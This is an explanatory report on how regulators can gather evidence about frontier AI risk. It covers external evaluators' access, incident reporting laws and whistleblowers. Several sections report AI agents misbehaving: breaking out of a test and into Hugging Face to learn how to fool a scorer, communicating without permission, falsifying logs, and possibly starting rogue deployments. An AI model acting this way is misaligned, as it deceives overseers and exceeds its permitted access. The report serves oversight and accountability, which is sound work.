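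Stoica proposes focusing on practices instead, through AI safety management systems. Independent assessors would keep examining how models behave in use, duties would grow with a model's impact and autonomy, and developers that monitored honestly and fixed problems quickly would have some legal protection. Airlines already use safety management systems, in which staff report small failures, managers look for the hazards behind them, and someone checks that the remedies work. A good system might well have caught Anthropic's misconfigured tests, because a checklist can cover whether a test machine can reach the internet. It is less useful against a model's first use in a biological attack, which may come without any small failures beforehand.

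Neither proposal removes the need for capability scenarios. A spending threshold determines which companies have duties, but the regulator still has to decide what a company must do before it releases a model that can take over a hospital network. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave those duties open and accept that some could concern models' properties. In the formula for one path to harm, a company's practices mostly affect whether its safeguards stay in place (K) and how well they work (B), while tests measure what the model can do (C). Goemans and colleagues warn that company rules do little about models that anyone can download, may favour established firms, and can turn into paperwork.

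### When a test result is testimony

A regulator still has to trust the developer to some extent if the developer chooses the tests, writes the prompts and decides what to publish, even though the argument for testing models was that this trust wouldn't be needed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's report on the model at its release in September, stated that internal measures did not show a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development. Outsiders had no way to check those measures, so they had to take the company's word about a capability.

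The wording also matters. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. By that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier one, so Anthropic's statement and METR's estimate can both be right. But METR thought the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the top of that range AI alone would have raised the pace to 2.6 times. A regulator that heard only that Anthropic had not seen a doubling wouldn't know how close Anthropic might be to one. Even METR's estimate relied partly on scores from Anthropic's own version of a public index, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported.

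Anthropic also wrote that the findings from external testing of Opus 5.5 were consistent with its conclusion. In its summary of that work, METR (2026) said that it had used five tasks over 10 business days of access to the model, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. METR also said that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. The word "consistent" was accurate, but a hurried reader could think the testing had confirmed Anthropic's conclusion.

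Rules that depend on test results can make this problem worse. If finding a dangerous ability brings extra duties, a developer has a reason not to look very hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection to laws that would apply only once a model has dangerous properties. A developer could test half-heartedly for a week and honestly report that it found nothing.

### Declare and justify

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers should have to publish every assumption behind their tests and defend each one, and that outside experts should then review the defence. A developer could keep back details that would help an attacker. For an existing model, the list would start with three assumptions, which in the hospital scenario would look like this:

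| Assumption | What the developer would declare | What might justify it |
|---|---|---|
| The testers considered every important threat | Criminals have no easier route than the ones in the scenario | A search for other routes by independent security specialists |
| The test is a good stand-in for the real task | A model that fails on the simulated network would also fail in a hospital | Results from copies of several real hospital networks |
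| The testers brought out the model's full relevant ability | Criminals could not get more out of the model than the testers did | A contest in which outsiders with a criminal's resources try to beat the testers' score |

Predictions about future models require seven more assumptions. One is that a milder ability will appear before the dangerous one, giving the developer enough warning to stop. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can currently justify this assumption rigorously, because the two abilities might appear together.

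They would let a regulator halt development if the developer did not list its assumptions or if reviewers found its reasons for them inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. Since they also believe several assumptions about autonomous AI can't be justified at present, a strict version of their rule might stop most frontier AI development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has called for such a halt, so they may not regard this as a drawback, though many governments would.

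A milder version would replace each assumption that the developer can't defend with a more cautious figure. With both safeguards in place, the hospital scenario gave 0.6 takeovers a year, below the threshold of one. If the developer can't show that its testers did as well as a criminal would, the regulator could use the top of the range for the model's success rate, 88% instead of 60%. The estimate rises to 0.88, and the model still passes. If the developer also can't show that a real hospital's defences would stop half of the attacks, the regulator would assume that they stop none, and the estimate rises to 1.76. The model then fails, which gives the developer a good reason to pay for a test on a defended network.

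## What can outside evaluators establish when the developer lets them in?

A developer that pays for a test on a defended network still has to convince the regulator that the test was fair, and the obvious way is to let outsiders run or check it. The regulator can then rely partly on the outsiders' evidence instead of the developer's word. How much it can do so depends mainly on what the developer shows the outsiders and lets them publish.

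| Kind of access | What the evaluator can check | What still rests on the developer's word | Who pays | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What a released model can do, and how well it refuses | Whether the company has stronger models inside | The evaluator or its donors | Nobody |
| Unreleased models | What a model can do before customers get it | How the company trained it, and whether this is the best version | Often the evaluator's donors, with free use of the model | Usually the developer |
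| The developer's own risk report | Whether the evidence in it supports the conclusion | Whether that evidence is accurate and complete | Often the evaluator's donors | The developer, which may also hold a veto |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal records, staff's accounts, and whether practice matches policy | Anything outside the agreed scope | The developer or the evaluator's donors | The developer, within limits that vary by contract |

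### Testing the model

Anyone with an account can test a released model, so a regulator could check whether the filters in the hospital scenario refuse to help, and the developer couldn't edit the results. But the public models may be well behind the ones inside the company. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released, according to The Indian Express. As thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out, scores for the public models alone were compatible with fairly steady progress apart from a jump at Mythos. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The acceleration became clear only when METR added the internal models.

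OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. Their tests of GPT-5 covered scheming, deception, hacking and planning laboratory work, among other areas. METR, one of the early testers, later asked people not to say that it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had worked under a confidentiality agreement, had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and had no formal agreement that those findings would affect a release. Terms have improved since then, and METR now publishes summaries of such tests. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that METR was not paid for testing Claude Opus 5.5, and that Anthropic could edit the summary but METR approved the final text.

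No test of a finished model can fully establish how the developer trained it. METR therefore asks developers to fill in an assurance checklist, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the one it gave Anthropic. The company had to say, for example, whether it had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, whether METR could get about as much capability out of the model as Anthropic's own staff had, and whether anything made the model's written reasoning look more innocent than it was. The answers are Anthropic's own attestations, and METR could not publish them. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read them, which gives anyone who knows an answer is wrong a chance to object.

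### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, combined such tests with a look at the companies themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. They also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR tested these models and some public ones.

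METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly resistant to the companies' security and monitoring. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more resistant within months. A customer testing the companies' products could not have reached METR's conclusion, because it depends on how well each company monitors its own agents.

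The companies had to approve any confidential facts that METR used, but they had no right to approve the report itself. METR nevertheless stated that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without any announcement. Companies could redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to the conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

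The most serious of these limits is that a company can leave without the public knowing it took part. If six companies joined such an exercise and the two with the most alarming results left, the public would read about the other four without knowing that the two worst were missing. Nothing suggests that this happened in the spring, but a regulator could rule it out next time by having the evaluator name every participant on the first day. The regulator would also want the comparisons between companies that METR avoided, since it has to decide which company to inspect first.

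METR says that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the design of the pilot and which redactions it chose to contest. Money seems to be less of a problem. METR accepts no payment for assessing risk, though developers have given it free tokens to run their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But donors can't give it access to unreleased models, and a developer that dislikes one report can decline to take part in the next, which would leave METR with much less to report on.

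### Reviewing the developer's own argument

In a risk report, the developer argues that its models are safe enough, and an outside reviewer looks for weak points in the argument. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of check "confirmation" and distinguishes it from an assessment in which outsiders use their own methods. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025.

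The first concerned possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but it found a mistake in Anthropic's answers on the checklist. The company had said that its training put negligible pressure on how the model wrote out its reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its intentions out of the reasoning that people read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The mistake apparently came from a misunderstanding within the company, and nobody seems to have lied.

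METR also wanted to compare the answers with what staff believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers who had not seen the answers, and METR could contact them privately, but it had interviewed only one when it published. That employee's account was consistent with the company's. If one relevant employee in five knew an answer was false, and METR chose people at random who spoke freely, one interview would reveal the problem 20% of the time and ten interviews about 89% of the time. Volunteers are not a random sample, so the real chances might be lower.

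Some later reviews have been harder on Anthropic. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's ability to work alone was a small survey of its own employees. METR added that it would have been less confident if customers had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer of a model that is still inside the company has no such record. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* stated that Anthropic's next report did not adequately support its conclusion, a verdict that a reviewer concerned only with protecting its access would not publish.

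A reviewer who sees the private version of a report can also compare it with what the company tells the public. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement reported the central estimate correctly but omitted how close it was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's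 early warning threshold.

All of this works only if the developer is trying to help. When METR published its first review, it acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. A dishonest developer could leave out one experiment with unfavorable results, and a reviewer who saw only what the developer shared might never suspect that the experiment existed.

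The review of Anthropic's August section on misalignment would have been particularly easy to manipulate. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a veto makes published reviews harder to interpret as a group, because readers can't tell whether less favorable ones were withheld.

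### From "employee-like access" to a contract

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman called this "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees can usually read internal messages, ask a colleague in another team what went wrong, and pursue a question in directions nobody planned.

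Later that month both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording doesn't specify how much the outsiders would see, so a company could honour the Accord while falling far short of what Altman promised.

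Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that Anthropic then became more flexible. On 15 October, the company announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues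 who work on the same risks.

Accounts of the exceptions differ. NDTV lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes them as subjects that Anthropic can redact from METR's reports. A regulator should find out which is right. If METR can see a model's architecture but not describe it, its conclusions can still take the architecture into account. If METR can't see the architecture, it can't verify what Anthropic says about it.

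Even evaluators with excellent access face a problem of scale. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs wrote in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams of them. Six people each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need more than twelve years to read, for example, the 9.2 million suspicious transcripts from Anthropic's search for break-ins. They could read a random sample of 2,880 in a day, but if they found no bad cases, there could still be as many as about 9,600 in the whole set, at 95% confidence. So METR can find common problems by reading, but to find rare ones it needs AI tools, good tips from staff, or both.

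### Who pays the evaluator?

Anthropic named Accenture, the consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator, before METR. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it directly, according to Tom's Guide, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture appears not to meet that standard. Anthropic lists independence among evaluators' needs and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

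Conflicts of interest are a well-known danger in financial auditing. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron, an American energy company, and about $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts, and in 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Even without a bribe, a partner at Accenture would know that reporting a serious problem with Claude might upset colleagues who sell it to the firm's clients.

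Faculty could still do useful work. Anthropic has good reason to want honest results in private, since an undetected fault can become an expensive incident, and a large consulting firm can supply more people than a nonprofit. There is more doubt about what Faculty would publish, and Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. A regulator could use Faculty's technical results if the company hands over the records behind them, but give little weight to a general statement from Faculty that Anthropic is careful.

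### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had already tried a form of embedding. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's internal monitoring. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI devices they used never left the building, as CNA reported. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. The researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but neither group has verified this.

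On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Besides METR, these are Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, and Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems. thezvi quotes many of the terms, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) gives further details of Apollo's. The table compares them with Anthropic's arrangements:

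| Evaluator | What it assesses | How its terms differ from an employee's access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Closest match, with exceptions such as model architecture | Its findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| Accenture (Faculty) at Anthropic | Models' abilities, weaknesses and behaviour | More limited than METR's | Less than METR |
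| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, on agreed models, periods and questions, with approved staff | Its conclusions, but OpenAI may redact the evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run, though METR sets its priorities within it | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
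| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with selected models and results | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Some of what it learns |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought only two could really talk to employees. If Apollo hears from someone OpenAI hasn't approved, it has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation. An assessor limited to approved staff might never have met the OpenAI team that noticed models communicating without authorisation in May.

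Apollo's rules also restrict how it can use conversations. If an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitor for a week in October, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If the relevant records are outside the agreed scope, OpenAI can prevent publication by declining to attest. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold data or request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators of GPT-4 had no comparable protections.

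OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Its assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. The company also says it has to balance access against security and confidentiality. That concern is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents of its own this year, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But security and confidentiality explain limits on what evaluators can take out of the building better than limits on whom they can talk to inside it. Keeping devices on the premises during the summer pilot already addressed much of the risk of evaluators taking sensitive information out.

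Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the new terms a retreat from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the evaluators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said that when he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all, given Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance, since OpenAI ostensibly fired them over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration, but a regulator doesn't have to trust them because the published terms support their main point. Their dismissal may make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell Apollo.

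So far OpenAI has narrowed Altman's promise. Its post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, links the agreements to the White House Accord instead. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that they plausibly meet that weaker standard, but his most important complaint is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Transluce may come closest early next year, when it and OpenAI intend to look at how test results affect decisions to release a model. A regulator that wanted to know whether OpenAI keeps its commitments would have to ask for a separate assessment.

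### When the evidence stays inside

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models best shows what deep access can achieve. It began before the September pledge and ran under separate terms. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers.

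Combining the interviews with other evidence was useful because the interviews alone could have misled the evaluators. In interviews and informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed. The two estimates are compatible because they measure different things, but a regulator who heard only from enthusiastic staff might have expected a much larger speed-up.

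The public can check very little of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

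McCandlish's second reason is a good one if the speed-up is dangerous, but it leaves readers relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. METR is more credible on this question, since it has no product to sell and found something that Anthropic's public report had played down. But it could still be wrong, and it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If her colleagues' conclusions rest on judgement, other experts need the evidence to be able to disagree with them.

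An auditor of company accounts can give a short opinion because accounting rules define what the opinion means. Until AI evaluators have comparable rules, a regulator should ask for the unredacted report and keep it confidential. This would protect Anthropic's secrets while letting a second group of experts examine the reasoning. The first serious test of the October agreement will come when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic considers useful to its rivals. Unless the law makes inspection compulsory, Anthropic could decide whether to show the regulator the redacted passages.

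## What evidence can a regulator get without the developer's consent?

METR can work inside Anthropic only because Anthropic lets it. Regulators in other industries have had to deal with companies that were hiding something, such as Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed the official American emissions test for years. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars turned the emissions controls fully on only when it detected a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

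The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not discover this itself. It tested only a few dozen cars a year, and neither its tests nor the manufacturers' checks on cars already in use had indicated a problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from some American diesels. It wanted to convince European legislators that diesels could run cleanly, and was not looking for fraud. The team tested three vehicles on the road and in the laboratory in the spring of 2013, according to a timeline by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported that one Volkswagen exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20.

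Evidence is strongest when the party being assessed controls neither the test nor the report. Volkswagen's software could recognise the official emissions test because it followed a fixed pattern. The university that tested the cars on a drive through California avoided that pattern, and Volkswagen had no say in what it published.

The measurements didn't show why the emissions were so high. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and began a voluntary recall in December 2014. It admitted to the software only after EPA and California's regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. The admission came on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the team delivered its final report. Establishing the cause of a problem that outsiders had found without the company's help took legal power over the company.

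### Testing released models unannounced

In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone can download the models' weights, so CAISI could run them on its own servers without DeepSeek's permission, and DeepSeek controlled neither the test nor the report. When testers used a common trick for getting past refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The American government had an interest in making a Chinese rival look bad, so it would be useful for someone in a third country to repeat the test.

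Unannounced tests are harder when a model runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer can see which account sent each request and could, in principle, give the regulator a more cautious version of the model. The regulator can check for this by sending the same requests from ordinary accounts. If the model complied with 5 of 500 dangerous requests from the regulator's known account and 50 of 500 from the others, the gap would almost never be due to chance. The developer might still have an innocent explanation, such as different filters for different kinds of customer. The regulator would then need the power to demand that explanation, as with Volkswagen.

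Even a perfect test of public models would not cover internal models, and an internal model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in.

### Who found out about the Hugging Face break-in?

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had detected the attack itself and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. It could list the credentials and internal datasets that the intruder had reached, but it didn't know which model was behind the attack.

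OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July OpenAI received an internal alert about suspicious activity in its own systems. While investigating, OpenAI found some credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them, but learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the following day.

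The full account came from three sources:

| What the public learned | Who supplied it | What people might otherwise have believed |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, from its own logs | Nothing had happened |
| The agents were OpenAI's and were taking a test of hacking ability | OpenAI, after contacting Hugging Face | A criminal or a hostile state had sent them |
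| OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs from May onwards | OpenAI, in its August report | The break-in came without warning |
| About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how their test's scoring worked | METR and Redwood Research, from records that OpenAI supplied | The agents were only after the answers |

Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have discovered the break-in without Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI's own alert came six days after the attack ended. Even if the company had worked out what happened, it would have been under much less pressure to tell the public. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might still be looking for a human attacker.

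Victims can report only what they notice, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. Investigating is also difficult for victims. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it had to use an open-weight model instead. A regulator could ask developers to give verified victims a quick way past such safeguards.

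### What the developer and the investigators added

The warning signs are the most valuable part of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), because no outsider could have known about them. In May, one team saw agents communicating without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led other staff to agents in a hacking test that were also communicating without permission and were reaching into OpenAI's internal network. The on-call team decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, another alert led staff to a more serious compromise of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some fixes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

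OpenAI showed candour by volunteering all this, but it also chose what to include. Forlini noted that the report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's own account contains much more technical evidence.

Outside investigators corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' motive. When OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility in July, it wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, days before the attack. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. This matters to a regulator because a model that tries to deceive an automated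 check might also try to deceive the software that monitors it.

The three investigators depended heavily on OpenAI. They spent six days on its premises, looked only at dates OpenAI chose, and could not question the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit, so nobody independent has confirmed its account of the warnings. But OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they said their first set was incomplete.

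The investigators also had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to read, so they relied mostly on AI to read them. One of the AI readers was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Readers of the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, pointed to a case in which an AI reader had failed to make clear that one of the agents was being deceptive. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. A regulator therefore can't assume that a developer's logs are intact, and should require copies that the models can't access. Hugging Face's logs are especially useful because OpenAI did not control them.

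METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the models would have done worse in other circumstances. A full investigation could take months. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, already works with similar independence. It sets its own scope, can compel evidence, and lets manufacturers help establish the facts but not analyse the probable cause.

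### Did OpenAI have to report it?

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell California about the break-in. According to the article, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires a developer to report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The exception for tests applies only to this kind of incident, and only to tests designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, so the exception may not apply. But the agents' actions were mostly aimed at fooling a scorer, and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people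 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the incident, and OpenAI would be the first to decide. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition but sets a deadline of 72 hours rather than 15 days. The 72 hours begin once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Neither deadline would have made a difference in July, since OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly a day after it identified its agents.

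A duty to report near misses might have alerted a regulator before the agents got into Hugging Face. If the alert of 27 June had counted as an incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. The regulator might not have stepped in, but somebody senior at OpenAI would probably have read the report before it went out, and the company's leaders did not learn at the time how serious the problem was. The rule would need a sensible threshold to keep trivial reports from overwhelming regulators. It could cover any case in which a model gains access to someone else's system without permission, or administrator-level control of one of the developer's own.

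The public will not see individual reports in California or New York, because both states' laws exempt them from public records requests. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later.

Both laws also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement could still break the law.

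### Employees who know something

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The month before, journalists had revealed that OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal act. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism, to set up anonymous channels to their boards and to regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

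SB 53 protects some employees who report on a developer without its consent. They must have a job that involves managing the risk of critical incidents, and they must report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The developer may not punish them, or bind them by contract to keep silent, for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection doesn't cover going to a journalist.

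The high threshold could discourage someone with early evidence. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had wanted to tell California about the agents' unauthorised messages in May. The messages were then a puzzling fault in a training run, and few lawyers would have assured the engineer that this fault posed a specific danger of 50 deaths. A law could instead protect any employee who reports a breach of the developer's published safety framework, or a model that has escaped its permitted environment, without requiring the employee to predict how bad the result might be.

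Whistleblower protection varies widely by jurisdiction. New York's final law contains none, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Since its stock market listing, Anthropic has also been subject to the US laws that protect employees of public companies who report securities fraud, which could include misleading investors about safety.

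Whistleblowers are most useful for revealing a gap between what a company says and what its staff know. But they may be mistaken or bear a grudge, and most see only a small part of the company. A regulator should treat a complaint mainly as a guide to which records to demand. If an employee reports that managers overruled a safety team on 3 May, the regulator can demand that day's messages, and the case no longer depends on whether the employee is trustworthy.

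### Powers to demand documents

Authorities on both sides of the Atlantic can compel developers to hand over information, but their powers differ greatly:

| Authority and law | What it can require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission: AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101 | Documents, answers and access to a model, including source code; it can also order a model's withdrawal | Covers general-purpose models on the EU market |
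| California: SB 53 | A safety framework, incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Gives officials no power to test models |
| New York: RAISE Act | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement with the developer's main owners and contacts | Applies from 2027 |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Audits | Applies from 2028 |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC): FTC Act, Sections 6(b) and 20 | Documents, written answers and testimony | Concerned with competition and consumers, not safety as such |

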